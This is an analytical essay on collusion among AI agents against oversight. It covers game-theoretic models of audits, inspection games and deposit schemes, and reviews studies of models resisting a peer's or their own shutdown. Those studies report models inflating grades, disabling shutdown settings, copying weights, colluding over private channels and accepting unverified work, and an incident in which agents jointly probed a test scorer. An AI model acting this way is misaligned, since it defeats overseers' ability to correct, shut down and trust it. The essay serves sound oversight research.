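A third option is to stop B from transferring anything to A. A then has no reason to act on the pair's incentive and goes back to writing plain reports. The pair still has the incentive, because by definition it depends only on the sum of the two utilities. In the two-key case, blocking transfers has no effect, because neither agent needs to compensate the other.

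| Change | Pair's instrumental control incentive | Value of control in the report case | Can A and B both gain from flattery? | Can both agents gain by acting in the two-key case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 1.2 | yes | yes |
| Members cannot influence shutdown | no | 5 | no | no |
| Same payoff on or off | no | 0 | no | no |
| No transfers | yes | 1.2 | no | yes |

### Audits

Now suppose the operator keeps using A's report but audits it with probability p. If the audit finds that A altered the report, B shuts down for certain. If the report is plain, the audit changes nothing. Flattery then leads to shutdown with probability 0.1 + 0.9p, and the pair expects

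0.8 + 10(0.9 − 0.9p) = 9.8 − 9p.

A plain report still yields 6, so audits deter the pair if p is more than 3.8/9, or about 0.42.

An analyst who examined each member separately would recommend no audits at all, because neither A nor B would seem to need deterring.

Audits can deter the pair from flattery without removing its instrumental control incentive. If p is 0.6, the pair can still influence shutdown, but flattery raises the chance of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.64.

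The required audit rate hardly depends on how many agents have a stake in the report. If their stakes add up to v, audits deter them when the audit rate p exceeds 0.444 − 0.222/v. At a rate of 4/9 (0.444), flattery leaves the chance of shutdown at exactly 0.5, so A can't offer its partners a lower chance, however many it has. This works because every agent with a stake shuts down when an audit catches A, so the penalty grows with the coalition.

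A fixed fine does not grow with the number of partners. Suppose the coalition loses 10 if an audit catches A, and the audit does not affect shutdown. With one partner like B, the operator needs an audit rate above 0.38. With two, it needs a rate above 0.78, and with three, even auditing every report would not be enough.

False alarms also raise the required rate, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an audit wrongly flags a plain report 20% of the time, and B then shuts down, the required rate rises from 0.42 to 0.475.

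### When the overseer chooses whether to audit

So far, the audit rate has been fixed. An overseer who decides each time whether to audit may do so less often, since audits take resources. Game theorists study this problem using inspection games. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes these as models of an inspector who checks whether another party, the inspectee, keeps to the rules.

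Suppose an audit costs the overseer 1, and catching an altered report prevents harm worth 5. If the pair never alters its reports, the overseer has no reason to audit. If the overseer never audits, the pair alters every report, which gives the overseer a reason to audit every time. The pair then has a reason to stop. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise. The pair alters its report with probability 1/5 = 0.2, which makes the expected benefit of an audit equal to its cost and leaves the overseer indifferent about auditing. The overseer audits with probability 0.42, which leaves the pair indifferent about altering its report. About 12% of reports are then both altered and unaudited.

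Heavier penalties do not reduce the rate of alteration in this equilibrium. If being caught carried a further penalty of 10, an audit rate of 20% would be enough to make the pair indifferent between altering a report and leaving it unaltered, so the overseer would audit less. The pair would still alter 20% of its reports, because that rate depends only on the overseer's costs and benefits. Lowering the cost of an audit does reduce alteration, and halving it to 0.5 would halve the rate to 10%.

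The overseer can reduce its expected loss by committing to an audit rate in advance. If it announces a rate slightly above 0.42 and keeps to it, the pair strictly prefers the plain report. The overseer's expected loss then falls from 1 to about 0.42, all of it from the audits. The pair gets 6 with or without the commitment.

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this kind of commitment leadership by the inspector. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds the same pattern when an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over time. The inspector uses the same randomised schedule with or without commitment, but with commitment the inspectee obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend the idea to inspections that can raise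 false alarms. They conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspectee complies when the inspector announces its procedure beforehand.

The overseer's commitment to audit is hard to keep. Once the pair complies, each audit reduces the overseer's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the overseer has an incentive to stop. If the pair expects it to stop, deterrence fails. Something other than the overseer's judgement therefore has to trigger the audits, such as a random draw that it cannot override. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends random audits alongside those prompted by suspicious behaviour. It also recommends separating the people who develop and run the agents from those who monitor them.

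The overseer's own reward can also give it a reason to allow alterations. Suppose it receives 5 for every alteration it catches and loses nothing for those it misses. It would then do best to commit to a rate just below 0.42, at which the pair alters every report. It would earn about 0.42 × (5 − 1) = 1.7 per report, and more than half of the altered reports would go undetected.

Committing to a fixed rate also prevents the overseer from responding to what it sees. *Commitment versus Flexibility* analyses the opposite arrangement, in which the enforcer chooses its strategy after observing the offence. In the report case, suppose the overseer could always tell when a report looked altered but needed an audit to prove it. It would audit only those reports, since preventing harm of 5 is worth a cost of 1. The pair would expect this and write plain reports, so the overseer would never have to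 audit. Flexibility is better here only because the overseer can see the alteration. Without such a sign, it does better to commit.

### Changes that agents know about

Hammond and colleagues would call an announced audit a pre-policy intervention and a secret one a post-policy intervention, so agents can adapt only to announced audits. If the operator secretly starts auditing 60% of reports, the pair continues to flatter. Its expected payoff falls to 4.4, and the overseer loses an expected 0.6 on audits and 0.4 × 5 = 2 from the alterations it misses. If the operator announces the audits, the pair writes plain reports and gets 6, and the overseer loses only the 0.6. Secret audits cannot deter agents, but they can show how agents behave when they do not expect a check.

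Some members of a group may know about an intervention while others do not. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to these cases. They arrange the interventions in a sequence, and each agent chooses its policy at the point where the game matches that agent's beliefs. The analyst then fixes that policy and applies the remaining interventions. Mishra and colleagues prove that such a sequence exists for any combination of agents and interventions, though it may have to reverse earlier interventions so that one agent can be unaware of something another has already taken into account.

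In the report case, it matters which agent hears about the audits. Suppose B has a standing offer to pay A 2.1 for each flattering report, and the operator audits 60% of reports. If only A knows about the audits, A still flatters, because it gets paid whether or not B shuts down. If B knows, it withdraws the offer, because flattery lowers its expected payoff from 5 to 3.6 even without counting the payment to A. The operator therefore needs to inform B, the agent with the stake, even though A writes the report.

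Commitment likewise works only if others know about it. Mishra and colleagues use a game in which a leader chooses action T or B and a follower chooses action L or R. The payoffs are below, with the leader's first.

| | Follower chooses L | Follower chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader chooses B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader gets more from T than from B whatever the follower does. Without commitment, it therefore chooses T, the follower chooses L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader openly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. The leader does best by committing to choose T two-thirds of the time, which is just low enough for the follower to go on choosing R, and gives the leader about 3.67. But if it secretly commits to B, the follower still chooses L and the leader gets only 1. (The paper's text says 2, which does not match its own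 payoffs.)

These calculations assume that agents that hear about a change respond to it rationally, but agents that have learned to collude may keep doing so after the incentive is gone.

### When extra information hurts

Extra information never hurts a lone agent, but it can hurt a player in a game because other players may respond when they learn that the player is better informed. Ignoring the information would not undo their response.

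We can show this by adding an outsider, C, to the coin example. C decides whether to let the pair play. If it does, C gains 6 but has to pay the pair 10 whenever A's pick matches the coin. When the pair cannot see the coin, C expects to pay 5 and gain 1 overall, so it lets them play and the pair gets 5 on average. If the pair can see the coin, the outcome depends on whether C knows they can.

| Can the pair see the coin? | What C does | Pair's expected payoff |
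|---|---|---|
| No | Lets them play | 5 |
| Yes, but C doesn't know | Lets them play | 9.9 |
| Yes, and C knows | Refuses, because it would lose 4 | 0 |

Seeing the coin is worth 4.9 to the pair if C doesn't know they have seen it, and −5 if C does. C could represent an operator that gives agents a bonus for passing a surprise test but cancels the test if it learns that they have seen the questions. Coalition members may therefore have less reason to seek inside knowledge if they expect the overseer to find out. Analysts who hold the overseer's policy fixed would miss this effect.

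Information can also hurt a player that wrongly assumes others have it too. Mishra and colleagues describe two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who each get one year in jail if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets five years. A designer changes the rules so that both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. She now thinks mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, while Bob continues to defect. If she cooperates half the time, her expected sentence rises from 2 years to 3.5, and the total for both rises from 4 to 4.5. An overseer that rewards agents for staying away from the off switch should therefore tell all of them about the reward, unless it wants them to miscoordinate.

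### Changing one member

An overseer may be able to change only some of the agents. In the report case, making A write plain reports is enough, even though A has no stake in shutdown. In the two-key case, stopping either agent is enough, because the other then has no reason to act. If any three of ten agents can prevent shutdown, the overseer would have to stop eight.

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether guiding one agent can steer a whole team. The agents shared a reward for their main task, and several equilibria earned the maximum reward. To lead the team to a particular equilibrium, the researchers gave one agent an extra goal and a module that influenced its decisions. The other agents received no guidance and had to adapt to the guided one.

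They tried this in a simulated navigation task and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. In Hanabi, the extra goal was to follow a convention that human players use. The team learned the convention and played at least as well as teams trained with more centralised methods. Guiding every agent worked about as well for the main task but often failed to achieve the extra goal. When the researchers kept the extra reward but removed the module, the agents achieved the extra goal but did worse at the main task.

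These results do not show that an overseer could persuade a coalition to give up something it wants. Liu and colleagues require that the extra goal not conflict with the main task, so the team loses nothing by following it. In the two-key case, the agents get 9 each if they both act and 5 each if they do not. Guidance alone would not make them prefer the second outcome, so an overseer who wants it has to change an agent's payoffs or take away its options. The method also requires an accurate diagram of how the agents influence one another.

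### Paying agents to report each other

Rewards for reporting make it harder for members to trust one another. In the two-key case, suppose each agent leaves a deposit D with the overseer. If one agent reports the plan instead of acting, the plan fails and the reporter receives the other agent's deposit. The reporter then expects 5 + D, compared with 9 if both act, so it does better by reporting if D is more than 4. In the report case, A can gain at most 3.8 from a deal with B, so a deposit above 3.8 from B would make A prefer to report B's offer.

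The deposit does not change the coalition's incentive as we have defined it. One member's reward is the other's loss, so a report gives the two-key pair a total of 10, whereas carrying out the plan would give it 18. A coalition that maximised its total would never report. The deposit therefore works only on groups whose members put their own payoffs first, not on agents with a common goal.

Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards. One advantage of funding the reward entirely from the members' deposits is that the group as a whole gains nothing by doing this. The group might gain if the overseer adds its own money.

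In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built and tested a scheme of this kind. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. The first to report a group of colluders with valid evidence, before the collusion causes damage, receives the others' deposits. An agent that makes a report must put down a second deposit, which it loses if the report proves false. Cryptography hides who made the report so that the others cannot retaliate.

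In simulations, ten agents controlled by language models chose tasks from a shared pool, and two to five of them could collude by monopolising tasks or blocking others' access. The agents always colluded when there was no deposit, and colluded less as the deposit grew. With the models' randomness set to zero, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000, equal to the pay for ten tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 stopped at 2,000. At the highest randomness tested, collusion fell close to zero in all three models only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

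Liu and colleagues also tested the scheme with parts removed. Removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 from 63% to 85%. Removing the reward made collusion more common at every deposit level, and DeepSeek's rate climbed back to 53% at the deposit of 4,000. Penalties alone therefore did not reliably deter that model.

A small physical test resembled the report case. Two robot arms competed to collect blocks while a robot car, which could not collect blocks but could block the arms, moved around them. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profits to obstruct the other arm, and the car started an auction between the two arms. With the scheme, the models declined to collude, and some offered to report others.

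The deposit that worked in the paper's simulations is far smaller than the one its theory requires. The formula for a safe deposit assumes that colluders capture every task. For 1,000 tasks that pay 100 each, it gives 50,000, but the paper recommends 2,000. The smaller deposit presumably worked because collusion earned much less than the worst case, so it might not work where collusion earns more. The paper's comparison with two other defences is also weak evidence. It reports that the scheme kept exactly 100% of normal accuracy on all eight benchmarks. One would expect that result if no agent ever attacked, so it is little evidence of how well the scheme works when one does.

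Liu and colleagues assume that the system's manager is honest and that agents respond rationally to payoffs. The manager must also be able to verify reports, which could be hard in the two-key case, where the only evidence of a plan may be the two agents' expectations of each other.

### Rules borrowed from competition law

Regulators have long experience of breaking up cartels, in which firms secretly agree to fix prices or share out markets. Idowu and colleagues sort the regulators' methods into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and suggest counterparts for AI agents. Nobody has tested most of these proposals on AI agents, but the paper includes some earlier simulations. In one, algorithms that set prices on competing platforms learned to keep prices high, and the collusion almost disappeared as a penalty for above-average prices increased.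 Another proposal guarantees the income of the first algorithm to cut its price. The guarantee pays out only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs, so it costs nothing if it deters them from retaliating.

To use penalties, the overseer must know whom to penalise, which Idowu and colleagues consider especially difficult when coordination emerges from training. The report case suggests that this matters less when members can compensate one another. If B can pay A up to 4 for flattery, a fine on A deters the pair as effectively as an equal fine on B, because only the total fine affects whether they can reach a deal. If they can't compensate each other, the overseer has to penalise an agent whose own choices lead to the alteration. Fining either agent regardless of fault would also punish B for flattery it never asked for.

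AI agents can also escape a bad record in ways that firms cannot, because a developer can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. A sanction that applies only to future dealings has little effect if the agent returns under a new identity. A deposit paid in advance avoids this problem because the overseer already holds it.

Another proposal is to keep changing which agents work together. We can estimate its effect using the earlier case of two agents that protect each other from shutdown and stop if either fails to help. When they meet every round, they can sustain this if the discount factor is at least 0.2. If each agent meets a given partner in only one round out of ten, an agent that withholds help still gains 1 immediately but loses 4 only in the rounds when the two meet again, so the discount factor has to be at least 0.71. Agents that care a great deal about the future could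 still cooperate, unless the overseer also prevents them from recognising one another. Both measures would disrupt legitimate teamwork, which often depends on agents knowing who their partner is and what that partner did last time.

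## What have experiments with groups of AI agents shown?

In several experiments, AI agents have protected one another or broken rules together. Such behaviour can come from an incentive that the group has but its members lack, from a single model's disposition, or from an instruction to collude. The experiments so far reveal more about dispositions and instructions than about coalition incentives.

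### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would protect another model from shutdown when nobody had asked it to. The study covered eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as an agent at a fictional company and was given a task that would lead to a second agent's shutdown if done faithfully. In some scenarios, the model graded the second agent, and a low grade meant shutdown. In others, it could edit the setting that controlled shutdown, or had to clear a server that held the second agent's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

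The model learned about its peer from a record of their past dealings. In the main version, the record was a memory file that summarised 47 rounds of trust games and gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models protected the peer in some runs, even when the record described it as uncooperative. They did so more often when the record described it as cooperative, at rates of up to 99%. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which tested seven models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a cooperative peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually acted openly, refusing tasks that would shut the peer down and calling them unethical.

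The same team explains in a follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, that the comparison condition depends on the behaviour. For inflated grades, the researchers subtract how often the model inflates grades when nobody has mentioned shutdown. To see whether a model only pretends to comply, they compare its behaviour when it believes the company is watching and when it believes nobody is. For disabling the shutdown setting and copying weights, they test only whether the rate is above zero. The inflated grades are therefore better evidence of an effort to prevent shutdown, since a model might copy weights just because deleting a large file seems reckless.

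### Why this is not yet a coalition incentive

Only one agent acts in these scenarios. The peer is a name in a memory file and a set of weights on a server, so it can't make an offer or choose a policy. Without a second decision-maker, there is no joint policy to compare with what each agent would do alone.

The experiments show that a model may act as if another agent's survival were part of its own goal. In the report case, flattery lowers agent A's expected utility by 0.2 and raises agent B's by 4. If A also values each unit of B's utility at w units of its own, A gains from flattery when 4w is more than 0.2, which means w is above 0.05. A then has an instrumental control incentive on B's shutdown even if B offers nothing in return. In the mutual-protection case, helping lowers the helper's utility by 1 and raises the other agent's by 5, so two agents with w above 0.2 would protect each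 other without any agreement.

Peer-preservation could therefore make a coalition unnecessary. An overseer could prevent a bargain between A and B by blocking all payments between them, but A might still protect B if it cared about B.

The presence of a peer also seems to change how models respond to their own shutdown. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer present and 1% without one. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found the same pattern in two of the four models tested in a separate experiment. When the model was evaluating itself, mentioning a peer raised the self-preservation rate from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash.

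One possible reason is that the model treats its peer as needing it. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning, for example, included the claim that its shutdown would deprive the peer of a partner. Although this is one model's response to a description of another, it means tests that present a model as alone may underestimate how often it would resist shutdown as part of a team.

### Other explanations for peer-preservation

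Some critics suspect that the models recognised a simulation and behaved accordingly, according to *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, a commentary that relays reporting by Axios. Yujin Potter replied that the team had "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". The original paper lists several possible causes, including role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught models too broad an idea of harm. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know which is right.

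The follow-up varies the set-up in ways that can help to separate these explanations.

| Possible explanation | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| The model saves anything that looks valuable | They replaced the peer's weights with a customer database, and told the model that the company no longer needed it |
| The instructions leave room for interpretation | They added explicit instructions, such as not to move any files |
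| The prompt encourages independent action | They removed a passage telling the model to keep working and that it needed no permission |
| The model favours its own kind | They gave the peer the name of a different model family or a fictional model |
| The trust games suggest returning a favour | They replaced the games with chats about subjects such as weather, travel and astronomy |
| A fictional company signals a test | They used the name of the model's real developer |

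The researchers conclude, in the words of their title, that models resist the shutdown of other models "in defiance of user instructions". They also ran the server tasks in software that companies use for real agents, repeating each task 100 times with each of two models. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the peer's weights in that software too. In one run, it changed the date on the weights file to meet the company's rule for transfers, and its final summary cited the peer's high trust score.

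These more realistic runs don't show whether the models suspected a test. In 16 of them, the agent inspected the supposed weights and found almost all zeros, and in two of those 16, it also found the script that faked the file's size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result, but recommend more realistic environments for future work.

An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the core tests on five of the models, with 50 runs per condition. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to more cooperative peers. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also could not reproduce its published figures for Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had updated the model. The direction of the effect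 therefore seems more reliable than its size.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rate of protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI peer. With 50 runs per condition, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. Still, the result counts against the idea that models protect their peers out of loyalty to other AIs. It fits a more general reluctance to harm a colleague, which would be a disposition of the individual model.

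Other results from the replication also suggest that peer protection depends on the individual model. Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to protect peers more often. More reasoning time increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. When Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, its written reasoning almost always included an acknowledgement that this conflicted with its instructions and a justification for doing it, so the behaviour was seldom an oversight.

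### Two agents with a private channel

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study teams of agents that share a task, such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings or transferring patients between hospitals. The agents talk, and then each decides its own part of the plan. The team's score is the sum of its members' rewards, and the researchers can calculate the best possible score.

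The researchers tested nineteen models under three conditions. In the control condition, all agents used one public channel. In the unprompted condition, two agents also had a private channel but kept their ordinary cooperative instructions. In the prompted condition, the researchers also told those two to maximise the sum of their own rewards.

The researchers measured collusion in the agents' actions by calculating each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. A language model also rated the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The table compares both conditions with the control.

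| | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The instructions gave the prompted pairs the goal of the default coalition, so the results show how well models pursue that goal once they have it, but not that they would adopt it unasked.

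Under ordinary instructions, 11 of the 19 models made gains, which is weak evidence for what Nakamura and colleagues call "unprompted collusion". If the private channel made no difference and each model's result were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about 32% of the time, while at least 15 would rise only about 1% of the time.

The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy. In one example, an agent with ordinary instructions uses the channel to claim a job and suggest that its partner pick a different one. That could raise the pair's rewards without either agent intending to exploit the rest of the team.

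Regret has another drawback as a measure of coalition incentives, because it is calculated for one agent's choice at a time. In the two-key case, neither agent gains by acting alone, so both have zero regret when neither acts. They also have zero regret when both act, so regret doesn't show the 8 units that the pair would gain by going from neither acting to both acting.

Results from the hospital task support the idea that a coalition needs a member with influence. The researchers gave some coalitions a hidden aim and varied their membership. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of departments alone. When coalitions were told to damage the team's result even if doing so hurt them too, those with the resource agent raised the team's shortfall to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those of departments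 alone raised it to between 0.07 and 0.20.

The agents' messages alone were a poor guide to their behaviour. Some agents planned to collude but then did not carry out the plan. An overseer who reads the messages should therefore compare them with the agents' actions.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studies what happens to collusion after the incentive for it disappears. Two agents repeatedly check each other's work on computer code. Under the rules, an agent may accept the other's work only after seeing the complete log of how it was done. The logs run to thousands of characters, but each message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. Yet an agent earns 10 points for a verdict that correctly reflects whether the work was done properly. It usually was, so accepting usually earns the points.

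An episode counts as collusion if both agents accept. Cahyono saved each pair's history after two such episodes, then resumed it under different conditions. The study used three models, with 15 histories per model and 1,325 runs in total. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
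| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue. If the reward had stopped, replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended the collusion, because the newcomer always rejected unverified work. But the remaining agent still accepted it in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models, in the order of the table. If the reward continued, collusion usually returned. Pairs with one experienced agent colluded within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 for Gemini, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 for two fresh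 agents. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run, with or without an experienced agent. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

The agents went back to checking work properly as soon as Cahyono removed the limit on message length, which let the complete logs through. When Cahyono planted faults in one agent's work, the other agent accepted it in none of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek and in 2 of 45 for Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. This condition measures something slightly different, because accepting work no longer breaks the rule once the agent has seen the log, but it does show that the agents had not just started accepting everything.

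Despite its name, this collusion may not involve a coalition incentive. An agent can earn the reward by judging the other's work correctly, so accepting can earn it whatever the other agent does. One agent kept accepting when paired with a newcomer, which also suggests that each had separately learned what Cahyono describes as a belief that a summary is enough evidence. The partner still had some effect, since GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often with a newcomer than with their former partner.

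These results show that current incentives alone can fail to predict behaviour, because groups with the same incentives can behave differently. When the reward stops, accepting and rejecting earn the same, so a calculation based on reward predicts neither. Yet pairs that remembered their history nearly always accepted in two models and accepted more than half the time in the third, while pairs without that memory never accepted.

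The penalty is a harder case for incentive analysis. Assuming a wrong verdict earns nothing, accepting under the penalty earns 0 for sound work and −10 for faulty work, while rejecting earns 0 and 10 respectively. Rejecting is never worse, but most pairs kept accepting when given no explanation. They had only four episodes to learn from the lower rewards, and a longer trial might have changed their behaviour. Even so, an overseer who removes an incentive should also check that the behaviour has stopped.

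Part of an agent's memory was often enough to sustain the collusion. Deleting only the past chat ended it for GPT-6-Luna and reduced it to 45% for Gemini, but made no difference for DeepSeek. The study covers one type of task, follows pairs for only a few episodes after each change, and includes only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start might stop more readily. Agents in the study also had their full transcripts, whereas many deployed agents keep only summaries.

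### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unplanned coordination between AI agents happened by accident in July 2026, when agents that the AI developer OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent researchers to OpenAI to investigate, together with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

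METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and still sought a passing score.

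The scorer's verdict is an oversight variable, and each of these agents already had its own motive to influence it. Joining together gave them more means to do so, and METR says they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The incident therefore resembles the two-key case more than the report case.

Some agents also risked failing their own task by running experiments that produced information for the others. These agents could have been pursuing a collective goal, but individual incentives may explain their behavior more simply. METR notes that agents that thought they had already spoiled their own chances sometimes took these risks, and such agents had little to lose. Agents might also have expected to benefit from what the group learned.

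The incident shows that agents can form a large group without being told to, and that such a group can act against oversight. It can't show how much the coalition added to each agent's own incentive, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without the message board. The incident also wasn't an attempt to avoid shutdown. METR had a large body of evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, but it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts.

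### A direct test

None of these studies measures the members' incentives and the coalition's incentive separately and then changes the path that connects the members. An experiment based on the report case could do this. The design below is hypothetical, and its figures are invented to show the calculation.

Agent A reviews agent B's work for the operator. The payoffs are those of the report case, paid in points. The experimenter varies two things. First, B is either a live agent that can talk to A and give it points, or a script that does neither. Second, the operator either uses A's review or ignores it and shuts B down at random half the time. The agents know which conditions apply. Ignoring the review cuts the cross-member path. Suppose A writes flattering reviews at these rates.

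| | Operator uses the review | Operator ignores the review |
|---|---|---|
| B is a script | 30% | 10% |
| B is a live agent | 70% | 15% |

The path raises flattery by 20 percentage points with a scripted B, which measures A's own disposition to protect B, and by 55 points with a live B. The coalition adds the other 35 points. Subtracting the right-hand column removes flattery unrelated to shutdown, such as politeness. It also avoids the problem of extra communication in *COLOSSEUM*, because A and B can talk just as much whether or not the operator uses the review.

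With 50 runs in each of the four conditions, the margin of error on that difference would be about 22 percentage points, so detecting a smaller effect would take more runs. Adding a condition with a live B and a scripted A that always writes plain reviews would show whether B tries to influence the operator in some other way. Instructing A and B to maximise their combined points in another condition would show how much an explicit common goal raises the rate.

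The experimenter could also cut the path at its other end by giving B the same points whether or not it stays on. If A and B were acting on the coalition's incentive, this should reduce flattery about as much as ignoring the review does. If A flattered B just as often as before, this would probably mean that A cares about B's survival itself and not about B's points.

Points may matter less to the agents than the experimenter intends. To check, the experimenter can raise the number of points A loses by flattering. If the pair were maximising its total, A would stop flattering once the loss passed 4 points, as in the report case. If A cared only about its own points and got nothing from B in return, it would never flatter. If the rate of flattery barely changed as the loss grew, the points would not be causing the behaviour, and nobody could use them to calculate the agents' incentives.

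Agents should start each run with no memory of earlier runs, since *Sticky Collusion* found that a shared history can sustain behaviour after its cause has gone. Some pairs could then continue after the operator stops using the reviews, to measure how quickly flattery falls. The two-key case would need a different experiment, because its diagram stays the same whether one agent or two must act. The experimenter would vary how many agents are needed to prevent shutdown and whether the agents can talk beforehand.
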